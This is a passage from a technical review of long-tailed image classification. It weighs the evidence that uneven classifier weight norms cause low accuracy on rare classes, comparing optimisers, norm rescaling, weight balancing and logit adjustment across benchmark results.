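
Training a bias term makes the problem much worse. In the limit of many dimensions, ordinary cross-entropy then misclassifies every test example of the worst class. Logit adjustment fixes this, but the best offset is proportional to the number of examples in a class, not to the logarithm of that number. The derivation of the logarithmic offset assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct, but they aren't when it fits five noisy examples perfectly. Logit adjustment does at least as well as margin adjustment when all classes have equal signal strength, but margin adjustment can be better when rare classes have stronger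 signals than common ones.

Class-dependent temperature, a method closer to norm correction, did less well. It divides each class's logit by a class-specific constant during training. Mor and Carmon construct cases with three or more classes in which its worst-class error approaches 50 percent while that of margin adjustment approaches zero.

Their predictions held up fairly well for kernel classifiers, a simple kind of non-linear classifier, trained on fixed features from the pretrained model CLIP. They held only partly when Mor and Carmon fine-tuned all of CLIP on imbalanced subsets of CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the theoretical offset was slightly better than the logarithmic one, but it was worse in the two tests with fewer classes. Fine-tuning changes the features and stops long before the infinite training time that the theory assumes.

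How far a classifier can fit noise depends on the number of training examples per feature dimension. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies this for two classes when only the last layer is retrained on new data and the loss gives extra weight to the rare class. With unlimited data, the right weight is the common class's frequency divided by the rare class's. When the classifier can separate the training data perfectly, weighting has no effect on the solution. Between these extremes, weighting works, but the rare class needs a weight above the frequency ratio. For squared-error loss with five training examples per dimension, 20 percent of them from the rare class, the right weight is 7, while the frequency ratio is 4.

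Their formula has a solution only if the number of rare-class examples is more than half the number of feature dimensions. Below that, the rare class has higher error than the common class whatever the weight. With 2,048 features, the rare class would need more than 1,024 examples. Real features may have a lower effective dimension, and Stromberg and colleagues use that dimension when they apply the theory to images, but a class in the Few group has fewer than 20 examples.

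## Measured weight norms in networks trained on long-tailed data

### From face recognition to ImageNet-LT

The idea that short weight vectors reduce accuracy on rare classes came to long-tailed recognition from face recognition. In 2017 Guo and Zhang studied training sets in which most people had many photographs and some had only one. Guo and Zhang found that the people with one photograph ended up with shorter weight vectors, so they added a term to the loss that pushed those vectors towards the average length of the others. In *BBN*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2019) applied similar reasoning to long-tailed data and took the class with the longest weight vector to be the one the classifier favours.

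Also in 2019, Kang and colleagues made the measurement later studies usually cite. They trained on ImageNet-LT using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. They then sorted the 1,000 classes from largest to smallest, plotted the norm of each class's weight vector, and found that the norms fell along with class size.

The same figure includes a classifier retrained on frozen features. Retraining started from random weights and ran for ten more epochs, drawing every class equally often. The resulting norms were nearly equal across classes, though slightly larger for the Few classes. The Few classes had no new images at this stage, but their existing images were repeated more often. Norms therefore seem to depend on how often a class comes up in training rather than on how many different images it has.

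Kang and colleagues describe the relation between norm and class size as a positive correlation but give no coefficient. They also do not say how much the norms vary among classes of about the same size. Neither they nor the later studies in this section report whether, among such classes, those with longer weight vectors have higher accuracy. That comparison would be informative because the 136 Few classes of ImageNet-LT have between 5 and 19 training images each, so class size would explain little of any strong link between norm and accuracy within that group.

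Accuracy can vary for reasons other than class size. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective*, trained on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 100. They replaced some images of the most common class with blends of that class and the rarest one, still labeled as the common class. As the share of blends grew, accuracy on the rarest class fell, although the number of images in each class stayed the same.

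In another experiment, Liu and Liu held one CIFAR-10 class at 100 images and raised the other nine from 100 to 5,000 images each. They saw no obvious downward trend in the small class's accuracy, which should have fallen if relative frequency sets the norms and the norms set the accuracy. But they did not measure norms, so the small class's weight vector may not have become shorter relative to the others. Fang and colleagues did find a drop in accuracy in a similar experiment with only five or six images in each rare class.

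### Replications with SGD

Zhou and colleagues used SGD with momentum to train a ResNet-32, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 50, and measured the norm of each class's classifier weights. After ordinary training with cross-entropy, larger classes had larger norms. Two common remedies for imbalance, re-sampling and re-weighting, made the norms more even across classes. Re-sampling draws every class equally often, and re-weighting multiplies the loss on each image by the inverse of its class size.

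Their network, BBN, has two branches that share all their layers except the last block, and each branch has its own classifier. One branch receives images in their original proportions, while the other samples rare classes more often than common ones. The norms were larger for common classes in the first branch and for rare classes in the second. This agrees with the retraining result on ImageNet-LT, since in each branch the classes sampled more often had larger norms.

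When Zhou and colleagues combined BBN's two classifiers, the norms were almost equal, with a standard deviation of 0.148 across the ten classes, smaller than for the other methods. They offer this as an explanation for BBN's lower error, 17.82 percent compared with 25.19 percent for ordinary training. But BBN also has different features and an additional block, so its nearly equal norms may have contributed little. The standard deviation is also an awkward measure, because halving every weight vector halves it but, if there are no bias terms, changes no predictions. The ratio of the longest vector to the shortest would stay the same.

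In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022) tracked the norms while training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, again using SGD with momentum. Without weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, the norms for all classes grew throughout training, and those for common classes grew much faster. The filters in earlier layers also had uneven norms, although those filters don't belong to particular classes.

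Weight decay made the classifier's norms smaller and slightly more even. If the norms caused most of the accuracy gap, the gap should have narrowed slightly too. In fact it widened:

| CIFAR-100-LT, imbalance factor 100 | Many | Medium | Few | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | 64.05 | 35.80 | 11.43 | 52.6 |
| With tuned weight decay | 76.94 | 44.28 | 12.17 | 64.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement went to common and medium classes. The gap also widened on ImageNet-LT, from 42.8 to 54.3 points, and on iNaturalist 2018, from 10.8 to 13.0 points. But Alshammari and colleagues plotted the norms only for CIFAR-100-LT. These results show that the gap can grow by 12 points without a matching increase in the unevenness of the norms. They do not refute the weight-norm account, because weight decay acts on the whole network and probably improved the features of common classes.

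Li and colleagues reported in 2020 that object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, also ended up with classifier weights of uneven magnitude when trained on heavily skewed data.

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, plotted classifier weight norms on ImageNet-LT, Places-LT and iNaturalist 2018 to see how they change under mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and the corresponding blends of their labels. On all three datasets, mixup made the norms of tail classes larger and those of head classes smaller, and they concluded that it may favour tail classes. The plots show the classifier after a second stage of training with equal sampling of classes, so they provide little evidence about joint training, although other papers sometimes treat such plots as further confirmation of the original finding.

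Their accuracy figures for ImageNet-LT do not fit that reading very well. They tried three sizes of ResNet and two ways of adjusting the classifier in the second stage: training new weight vectors, or keeping the directions of the old vectors and learning only a scaling factor for each class. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they added mixup to the first stage.

| Network | Second stage | Change on Many | Change on Few |
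|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | New weight vectors | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| ResNet-101 | New weight vectors | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| ResNet-152 | New weight vectors | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Learned scaling | +1.1 | −1.9 |
| ResNet-101 | Learned scaling | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | Learned scaling | +2.0 | −1.0 |

Accuracy on Many classes rose in all six comparisons, although the norms of head classes had fallen. With learned scaling, accuracy on Few classes fell in two of three cases, although the norms of tail classes had grown. Mixup also changes the features, and Zhong and colleagues credit it with better representations, so the change in features may have outweighed the change in norms. Even so, changes in norms poorly predicted which classes would gain accuracy.

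### The opposite pattern under Adam

All the measurements so far come from networks trained with SGD. Menon and colleagues compared SGD with Adam on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They trained a ResNet-32 five times with each optimiser and plotted the mean and standard deviation of each class's weight norm over the five runs.

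Under SGD with momentum, the norms correlated strongly with class frequency. Under Adam, they were either unrelated to frequency or larger for rarer classes. The balanced error was about the same with both optimisers. If the norms largely determined accuracy on rare classes, the balanced errors should have differed too, unless better results on rare classes happened to cancel out worse results on common ones.

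Networks with equal balanced error can have different accuracy gaps between common and rare classes. Suppose half of the classes are common and half rare. A network with 70 percent accuracy on the common half and 10 percent on the rare half has a balanced error of 60 percent, and so does a network with 40 percent accuracy on both. Menon and colleagues do not report accuracy on common and rare classes separately for the networks they trained with Adam. However, they treat those networks as still needing a correction for class imbalance, which would make little sense if the gap had disappeared.

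The paper also omits the learning rate and weight decay used with Adam, and weight decay affects norms. Its appendix introduces a further check of the result under Adam but does not contain one.

In the plots, the norms under the two optimisers lay between roughly 8 and 13 on CIFAR-10-LT and between roughly 4 and 7 on CIFAR-100-LT. The longest vector was therefore probably less than twice as long as the shortest, even with an imbalance factor of 100. The model by Thrampoulidis and colleagues gives a ratio of 2.40 for ten classes at the same imbalance, but it assumes two class sizes and very long training. Even a ratio of 1.6 moves the boundary between two weight vectors at right angles about 13 degrees towards the tail vector. How much accuracy the tail class loses depends on how many of its images have features in those 13 degrees.

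In *Long-Tailed Recognition on Binary Networks by Calibrating A Pre-trained Model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained binary networks on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 100. Binary networks store each weight in a single bit to save memory and computation. With SGD, the tail classes had shorter weight vectors than the head classes, both with and without weight decay. With Adam and no weight decay, the tail classes had longer weight vectors than the head classes.

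Kim and colleagues' comparison rules out weight decay as the explanation, because the pattern differed between SGD and Adam even when neither used it. However, their SGD networks had hardly learned the task, reaching 13.24 percent accuracy with weight decay and 15.46 percent without it, while Adam gave more than 30 percent. The short tail vectors under SGD could therefore reflect an early stage of training. Long tail vectors are not peculiar to binary networks, because a full-precision version of the same network trained with Adam also had longer tail vectors than head vectors, though the length rose less steeply towards the tail.

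Kim and colleagues argue that large weight norms for tail classes would lower accuracy on head classes. This reverses the weight-norm account, and they do not test it by comparing head and tail accuracy in these networks. A later experiment in the same paper allows a rough check. They trained binary networks to imitate a large network pretrained on other images. When they first adapted the large network's classifier to the long-tailed data, the binary network's norms were more even. Averaged over twelve datasets, head accuracy rose from 53.55 to 62.99 percent and tail accuracy from 32.47 to 42.57 percent, so the gap barely changed, from 21.1 to 20.4 points. They measured the norms only on CIFAR-100, so the comparison is loose, but it provides no evidence that more even norms narrowed the gap.

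The table lists the studies that measured norms after training the whole network on long-tailed data with ordinary cross-entropy.

| Study | Data | Network | Optimiser | Tail vectors compared with head vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | ImageNet-LT | ResNeXt-50 | SGD | Shorter |
| Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, imbalance 50 | ResNet-32 | SGD | Shorter |
| Alshammari and colleagues | CIFAR-100, imbalance 100 | ResNet-32 | SGD | Shorter |
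| Menon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, imbalance 100 | ResNet-32 | SGD | Shorter |
| Menon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, imbalance 100 | ResNet-32 | Adam | Longer or unrelated to frequency |
| Kim and colleagues | CIFAR-100, imbalance 100 | Binary ReActNet-A | SGD | Shorter |
| Kim and colleagues | CIFAR-100, imbalance 100 | ReActNet-A, binary and full precision | Adam | Longer |

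### How the optimisers treat rare classes

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give independent evidence in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that Adam and SGD treat rare classes differently. They wanted to explain why Adam works so much better than SGD for language models, where the classes are words or parts of words and most are rare. To test whether this imbalance was responsible, they recreated it with images.

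One experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with ten classes, plus about 10,000 new classes. Each new class consisted of five copies of existing images with a small barcode added in one corner. The ten original classes had about 5,000 images each, so the common and rare classes each supplied half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam reduced the training loss on both halves. On the original MNIST, both optimisers reduced the loss to zero.

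Kunstner and colleagues got a similar result with a ResNet-18 on a subset of ImageNet in which the $k$-th most common class had a frequency proportional to $1/k$. SGD and Adam did about equally well on a balanced subset with a similar number of images, but SGD was slower on the imbalanced one. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, showed the same difference. They attribute the difference to the size of the steps, which shrink with class frequency in gradient descent but much less so in Adam. They ruled out the random choice of images as the cause, because the difference remained when each step used the whole training set. Giving more weight to the loss on rare classes helped SGD.

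This makes the measurements under Adam more credible, since an optimiser that takes larger steps for rare classes could well give them longer weight vectors. But Kunstner and colleagues measured training loss and did not report norms. Imbalance also did not always slow gradient descent, which fitted common and rare classes equally fast when the inputs were nearly at right angles to one another. Rare classes supply a large share of the images in their data, unlike in the usual benchmarks. In ImageNet-LT, the Few classes supply only 1.4 percent.

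Fitting the training images faster does not necessarily improve accuracy on new ones. If Adam fits rare classes sooner and gives them weight vectors at least as long as those of common classes, yet reaches about the same balanced error, then neither slow fitting nor short vectors can be the main obstacle in those networks. Other possible obstacles include poor features and weight vectors that point in the wrong direction. This inference combines results from different datasets and networks, so it is suggestive at best.

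### The first two tests

In every study in the table, networks trained with SGD on long-tailed data have larger classifier weight norms for more common classes. The datasets range from ten classes to 1,000. This consistency is convincing even though none of the studies reports a correlation coefficient. However, the claim that long-tailed training produces smaller weight norms for rare classes is too broad unless the optimiser is specified.

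The second test was whether the weight-norm pattern appears in every setup that produces the accuracy gap. The results under Adam indicate that it does not. Weight norms can remain a general explanation only if networks with large weight norms for rare classes are shown to have no gap, or a reversed one. Otherwise, weight norms can explain the gap only in networks trained with SGD, and the gap under Adam needs another cause, which might also contribute under SGD.

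Raw norms could be misleading under Adam, because the weight vectors may include a component that all classes share and that does not affect the predictions. Head classes might still have longer vectors, as the account predicts, after the average vector over all classes is subtracted. Menon and colleagues and Kim and colleagues plotted the raw norms, so their figures do not show whether this is so. But in the models in *Predicted Class Correction*, rare classes lay further from the average vector, which suggests that subtracting it would not restore the predicted pattern in every network.

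The evidence under Adam is also narrow, since it comes from two studies that both used 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR images. No study in this section measured the norms of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-LT with AdamW, the usual optimiser for such networks and a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Experiments by Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimiser also matters for transformers, but they do not show which classes end up with the longer weight vectors.

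## Experiments that equalise or reorder the weight norms

### Rescaling a trained classifier

If short weight vectors cause most of the accuracy gap, lengthening them in a trained network should close most of it. Kang and colleagues tried this with a procedure they call τ-normalisation:

1. Train the features and classifier together in the usual way.
2. Divide each class's weight vector by its own norm raised to the power τ, so that $\tilde w_k = w_k / \|w_k\|^{\tau}$, and drop the bias terms.
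3. Try several values of τ and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation images.
4. Classify the test images with the rescaled vectors.

The features and weight directions stay the same. Each norm becomes $\|w_k\|^{1-\tau}$, so τ = 0 changes nothing and τ = 1 makes all the norms equal. Values in between remove part of the difference. At τ = 0.7, a common class's weight vector that was twice as long as a rare class's ends up 1.23 times as long.

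Learnable weight scaling also keeps the features and the directions of the weight vectors fixed, but it multiplies each vector by its own factor $f_k$. Kang and colleagues learned these factors from the training images, sampling every class equally often. On ImageNet-LT the method has 1,000 adjustable numbers, while τ-normalisation has one. The resulting norms need not be equal.

| Dataset | Classifier | Many | Medium | Few | Accuracy gap |
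|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Joint training | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet-LT | τ-normalisation | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 28.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | Learnable scaling | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 29.9 |
| Places-LT | Joint training | 45.7 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| Places-LT | τ-normalisation | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 6.0 |
| Places-LT | Learnable scaling | 40.6 | 39.1 | 28.6 | 12.0 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Joint training | 72.2 | 63.0 | 57.2 | 15.0 |
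| iNaturalist 2018 | τ-normalisation | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.9 | −0.3 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Learnable scaling | 65.0 | 66.3 | 65.5 | −0.5 |

On ImageNet-LT, τ-normalisation reduced the accuracy gap between the Many and Few classes from 58.2 to 28.4 points. Of this 29.8-point drop, 23.0 points came from higher accuracy on the Few classes and 6.8 from lower accuracy on the Many classes. Overall accuracy rose from 44.4 to 49.4 percent. The Medium classes, which make up almost half of all classes, contributed more to that rise than the Few classes did.

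Since the features did not change, they must already have contained information that the original classifier did not use. In a typical Few class, the original classifier recognised about four of the 50 test images, and the rescaled one recognised about 15. This is the best evidence for the weight-norm account. But if norms explained the whole gap, Few accuracy should have approached 65.9 percent, and it rose only two fifths of the way there. Network size made little difference. Across six ResNets and ResNeXts, the gap was between 57.6 and 59.5 points before rescaling and between 26.4 and 29.2 points after.

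Learnable weight scaling left a gap of 29.9 points, so giving every class its own scaling factor did not help rare classes further. But the method may not have found the best weight norms for test images, because it learned the factors from images the network had already trained on for 90 epochs.

### Differences between datasets

τ-normalisation removed about half of the gap on ImageNet-LT, 84 percent of it on Places-LT and all of it on iNaturalist. On Places-LT, 23.6 points of the 31.5-point drop came from gains on Few classes and 7.9 from losses on Many classes.

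Better features may be one reason rescaling succeeded on Places-LT. For that dataset, Kang and colleagues started from a ResNet-152 pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, whereas they trained their ImageNet-LT networks only on the long-tailed data. If pretraining supplies good features for every class, the classifier is the main remaining problem, and rescaling should work well.

The group accuracies support this explanation less than the gaps do. After rescaling, Few accuracy was almost the same on the two datasets, at 31.8 percent on Places-LT and 30.7 percent on ImageNet-LT. The gap is smaller on Places-LT because Many accuracy is only 37.8 percent, compared with 59.1 percent on ImageNet-LT. The network recognises even common scenes poorly, which leaves less room for a gap. Places-LT also has about a third as many classes, so the accuracies are hard to compare directly.

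On iNaturalist, the network recognised 57.2 percent of images from Few classes before any correction, so its features for rare species were evidently quite good. Training a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs instead of 90 improved accuracy in all three groups, and τ-normalisation then reduced the gap from 14.0 to 1.8 points. With a ResNet-101 trained for 200 epochs, τ-normalisation changed the gap from 12.3 points to −3.6. Rescaling therefore seems to come closest to closing the gap where rare classes did fairly well to begin with or common classes did badly.

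### How the choice of τ affects the result

The best τ on validation images was 0.7 on ImageNet-LT, 0.8 on Places-LT and 0.3 on iNaturalist. At τ = 0.3, a head vector that was twice as long as a tail vector is still 1.62 times as long. The gap on iNaturalist therefore vanished while the norms were still clearly unequal, which counts against the claim that unequal norms cause the gap.

Kang and colleagues also report that, on ImageNet-LT, accuracy on the Many classes falls and accuracy on the Few classes rises steeply as τ increases from zero, so the gap after correction depends on the value of τ. They chose τ to maximise overall accuracy, which can be nearly flat over a range of τ in which the gap changes a lot.

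On Places-LT, the result depends heavily on how τ is chosen. Choosing it on validation images gave 31.8 percent accuracy on the rare ("Few") classes and a gap of 6.0 points. Choosing it by average per-class accuracy on the training set gave a τ of 0.6, with 25.3 percent accuracy on those classes and a gap of 16.1 points. Learning it with gradient descent gave a τ of 0.52, with 22.7 percent accuracy and a gap of 19.9 points. Overall accuracy varied by only 1.1 points. Norm correction therefore nearly closes the gap on Places-LT under only one of three reasonable ways to set τ. On ImageNet-LT, all three gave a τ of about 0.7, so the 28-point gap there is more dependable.

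### Exactly equal norms

Setting τ = 1 avoids the tuning problem because it makes all the norms equal, and the weight-norm account itself singles out that case. Alshammari and colleagues report results at τ = 1 for four trained networks. Three of them used a carefully chosen amount of weight decay: the two labelled "tuned" on CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, and the one on iNaturalist.

| Network | Many, before and after | Few, before and after | Gap, before and after |
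|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, no weight decay | 64.1 → 59.5 | 11.4 → 25.9 | 52.6 → 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, tuned | 76.9 → 76.1 | 12.2 → 20.9 | 64.8 → 55.2 |
| ImageNet-LT, tuned | 68.5 → 61.2 | 14.2 → 42.6 | 54.3 → 18.6 |
| iNaturalist 2018, tuned | 74.5 → 11.2 | 61.5 → 66.9 | 13.0 → −55.7 |

After correction, the norms are equal in every row, yet the accuracy gap ranges from 55 points in favour of common classes to 56 points in favour of rare ones. The ImageNet-LT results fit the weight-norm account well, since equalising the norms removed about two thirds of the gap and tripled accuracy on the Few classes. On CIFAR-100-LT with tuned weight decay, equalising the norms removed only about a seventh of the gap.

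The difference between the two CIFAR-100-LT networks fits the earlier measurements. Weight decay had already made the norms somewhat more even in one network, so equalising them changed less. The larger gap in that network must come mainly from the angles between features and weight vectors, which depend on both the features and the weight directions.

On iNaturalist, equalising the norms cut accuracy on the Many classes from 74.5 to 11.2 percent and overall accuracy from 65.4 to 51.3 percent. With equal norms, the network picks the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the image's feature vector. Most images of common species must therefore have been closer in angle to another class's weight vector than to their own, and the network had classified them correctly only because their own class's vector was longer. Joint training evidently fits lengths and directions to each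 other. The component that all weight vectors share may also contribute to the drop, since dividing a short vector by its norm magnifies that component, as in the model by Mor and Carmon.

Changing the norms after training weakens an experiment as a test of cause, because it does not recreate the network that training would have produced with equal norms. A bad result could mean that the original norms were harmless, or that the directions of the weight vectors did not suit the new norms.

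Equal norms also do not guarantee an unbiased classifier. Alshammari and colleagues averaged the predicted probability of each class over a balanced set of images from CIFAR-100. An unbiased classifier should give every class about the same average. After they equalised the norms, the averages were still uneven.

### Weight balancing

Alshammari and colleagues thought exact equality too strict and looked for gentler ways to even out the norms during training. They call their approach weight balancing, and it combines two old techniques. Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_k \|w_k\|^2$ to the loss, so it pulls hardest on the longest vectors. MaxNorm sets a ceiling δ on the norms. After each training step it applies

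$$w_k \leftarrow \min\!\left(1, \frac{\delta}{\|w_k\|}\right) w_k ,$$

which shortens any vector above the ceiling and leaves the others free to grow.

Training has two stages. The first trains the whole network with cross-entropy and tuned weight decay. The second keeps the features fixed and continues to train the classifier with weight decay, MaxNorm and a class-balanced loss, which counts images from rare classes more heavily. The table compares different versions of the second stage, all applied to the same features, on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100.

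| Second stage | Many | Medium | Few | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 44.3 | 12.2 | 64.8 |
| Class-balanced loss only | 77.0 | 45.9 | 13.6 | 63.4 |
| Class-balanced loss, equal norms | 76.4 | 48.2 | 21.6 | 54.8 |
| Class-balanced loss, MaxNorm | 76.5 | 49.2 | 20.7 | 55.8 |
| Class-balanced loss, weight decay | 72.8 | 49.7 | 31.8 | 41.0 |
| Class-balanced loss, weight decay and MaxNorm | 72.6 | 51.9 | 32.6 | 40.0 |

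Forcing the norms to be equal while letting the directions change left a gap of 54.8 points, almost the same as rescaling the old vectors. Weight decay did much better, and the full method raised overall accuracy from 46.1 to 53.4 percent. Its norms were slightly larger for rare classes, which Alshammari and colleagues took as a sign that the classifier had learned to emphasise those classes.

On ImageNet-LT, the full method reached 62.5 percent accuracy on Many classes and 41.5 percent on Few classes, a gap of 21.0 points. On iNaturalist, the gap was 1.5 points. These are large improvements, but the method changes the features, the weight directions and the norms, so they do not show that balanced norms are responsible.

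### How weight balancing works

In *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, Hasegawa and Sato (2023) attribute the success of weight balancing to better-separated features in the first stage and to an unintended form of logit adjustment in the second.

Fisher's discriminant ratio measures how well separated the classes are by comparing the variation between classes with the variation within them. A higher ratio means that a linear classifier can tell the classes apart more easily. On CIFAR-100-LT, weight decay raised the ratio for test images from 42 to 107. On ImageNet-LT, it raised the ratio from 158 to 299. One reason is that weight decay spreads out the features of different classes, which otherwise tend to point in similar directions.

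Better separation helped common classes most. On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy rose from 64.6 to 75.9 percent on common ("Many") classes, but only from 11.9 to 13.9 percent on rare ("Few") classes. The ratio summarises all classes in one number, so it does not show whether the features of rare classes improved as much as those of other classes.

Weight decay also changed the lengths of the features. Without it, the norm of a class's mean training feature had almost no relation to class size, but with it, the means of Many classes were between a fifth and a half as long as those of Few classes. The theory by Thrampoulidis and colleagues predicts this pattern, in which long features make up for short weight vectors, but Hasegawa and Sato did not find it in test images. If there are no bias terms, changing only the length of a feature does not change which class has the highest logit, but shorter features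 reduce the differences between the logits. Small errors in the features may therefore change the predictions for images from rare classes more easily than the training images suggest.

The longer training features explain the second stage. Strong weight decay keeps the new weight vectors so short that softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is then approximately

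$$\frac{\bar N}{N}\,(\mu - \mu_k) + \lambda w_k ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean training feature of class $k$, $\mu$ is the average of these means, $N$ is the number of training images, $\bar N$ is the harmonic mean of the class sizes and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. If $\mu$ is zero, the gradient vanishes at

$$w_k \approx \frac{\bar N}{\lambda N}\,\mu_k .$$

Each weight vector is therefore proportional to the mean feature of its class, with the same constant for all classes. Rare classes have longer mean features, so they end up with longer weight vectors, and the method reverses the order of the norms it was intended to balance.

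The derivation needs many classes or a large imbalance, and it fails, as Hasegawa and Sato expected, on CIFAR-10-LT, which has only ten classes. There, the features of rare classes were longer but their weight vectors stayed shorter. MaxNorm mattered little, since setting all the norms to one before the second stage gave almost the same final norms as applying MaxNorm throughout.

If the second stage implicitly adjusts for class frequency, an explicit adjustment should work as well. Hasegawa and Sato tested two kinds. The multiplicative version gives each weight vector a norm of $1/P(y)^{\gamma}$, where $P(y)$ is the class frequency, and keeps its direction. At γ = 0 the norms are equal, and larger values favour rare classes. The additive version is the logit adjustment of Menon and colleagues, which leaves the weight vectors unchanged. On ImageNet-LT, with the adjustment strengths tuned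 on validation images, they obtained the following results.

| Classifier during training | Adjustment | Many | Medium | Few | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 67.4 | 42.0 | 15.2 | 52.2 |
| Learned | Additive | 62.9 | 48.8 | 35.2 | 27.7 |
| Learned | Multiplicative | 62.8 | 49.3 | 34.4 | 28.4 |
| Fixed, equal norms | None | 68.4 | 43.6 | 17.7 | 50.7 |
| Fixed, equal norms | Additive | 64.0 | 49.6 | 35.5 | 28.5 |
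| Fixed, equal norms | Multiplicative | 63.4 | 50.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 |

With the learned classifier, the additive version, an offset that compensates for class frequency, gave almost the same accuracy in every group as the multiplicative version, although only the multiplicative version changed the norms. The improvement from rescaling is therefore weak evidence that the norms caused the accuracy gap.

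The two adjustments sometimes perform differently. On CIFAR-100-LT with a learned classifier, the multiplicative version reached 50.8 percent overall accuracy and the additive version 49.6 percent. The multiplicative version lost less accuracy on the Many classes and gained more on the Medium classes. So rescaling can work better in practice even though it lacks the consistency of logit adjustment. On ImageNet-LT, however, every adjustment left a gap of about 28 points, close to the 28.4 points that remained in Kang and colleagues' experiments with different features. The gaps may be similar partly because all these methods are tuned to maximise overall accuracy.

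### Equal norms throughout training

The lower half of the table describes networks whose weight norms were equal from the start of training. Hasegawa and Sato fixed the classifier as a simplex equiangular tight frame, the arrangement seen in neural collapse, and trained only the features. This avoids the mismatch between norms and directions that complicates rescaling a trained network.

Compared with a learned classifier, the equal-norm classifiers reduced the accuracy gap by only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100-LT, 1.3 points on mini-ImageNet-LT (a long-tailed subset of ImageNet) and 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT. On CIFAR-10-LT, the gap grew by 3.0 points. The equal-norm classifiers also had no bias terms, so neither longer vectors nor larger biases for common classes can explain the gaps of 50 to 61 points on the three larger datasets.

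*BCE3S* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained networks under a similar constraint, keeping every classifier vector at length one but letting its direction change. It replaces softmax with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a long vector for one class cannot affect the loss on another through a shared denominator. Two optional loss terms pull features of the same class together and push the classifier vectors apart.

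| CIFAR-100-LT, imbalance factor 100 | Many | Medium | Few | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 82.3 | 51.4 | 15.7 | 66.6 |
| Binary cross-entropy, unit norms | 81.1 | 55.1 | 17.4 | 63.7 |
| With evenly spread classifier vectors | 81.0 | 56.5 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| With both optional terms | 83.3 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 60.5 |

The loss term that spreads the vectors apart made their separation almost identical across classes, but the gap was still 61.8 points. The drop from 66.6 to 63.7 points cannot be attributed to the unit norms, because the loss changed too. The other rows keep unit norms and vary the loss terms, so they show how large the gap can be when norms are equal, but not how much the unit-norm constraint affects it. The classifier in these experiments also has bias terms, which could favour common classes, so the fixed classifiers of Hasegawa and Sato are a cleaner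 test.

A defender of the weight-norm account could reply that the features adapt. If the network cannot favour common classes with longer vectors, it can learn to place ambiguous images closer to the vectors of common classes. Cross-entropy rewards favouring common classes on long-tailed data, and the success of the additive adjustment with a fixed classifier suggests that the network still did so. On this view, unequal norms are one way for a network to express this preference, and preventing them shifts the preference elsewhere in the network.

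### Longer vectors for rare classes

Several methods make tail vectors longer than head vectors instead of equalising them. The simplest way is to set τ above 1. Alshammari and colleagues used τ = 1.9 on their CIFAR-100-LT network with tuned weight decay, so that a head vector twice as long as a tail vector became about half as long. Compared with equal norms, this reduced the gap from 55.2 to 43.0 points and raised overall accuracy from 49.6 to 51.3 percent. The features and vector directions were unchanged.

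In *Inverse Weight-Balancing for Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, Dang, Yang and colleagues (2024) aimed to reverse the order of the norms. They argue that the features of rare classes are more scattered than those of common classes, so a rare class needs a larger region of feature space than the equal share that equal norms would give it. Their evidence for the scatter is a set of t-SNE plots. These illustrate the argument more than they prove it, because t-SNE compresses the features into two dimensions and can distort distances.

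They first noted that the norms after joint training follow the logarithm of class size on CIFAR-100-LT, ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist. They then defined a target that runs the other way. For class $i$, with $N_i$ of the $N$ training images, it is

$$P_i = \lambda \, \log_2\!\left(\frac{N}{N_i+1}\right) \cdot \frac{1-\cos_i}{2} ,$$

where $\cos_i$ is the cosine between an image's features and the weight vector of the class, and λ controls the strength of the reversal. The logarithm is about 6.5 for the largest class in ImageNet-LT and 14.2 for the smallest. In a second stage with fixed features, a penalty pulls the norms towards this target while a class-balanced loss trains the classifier.

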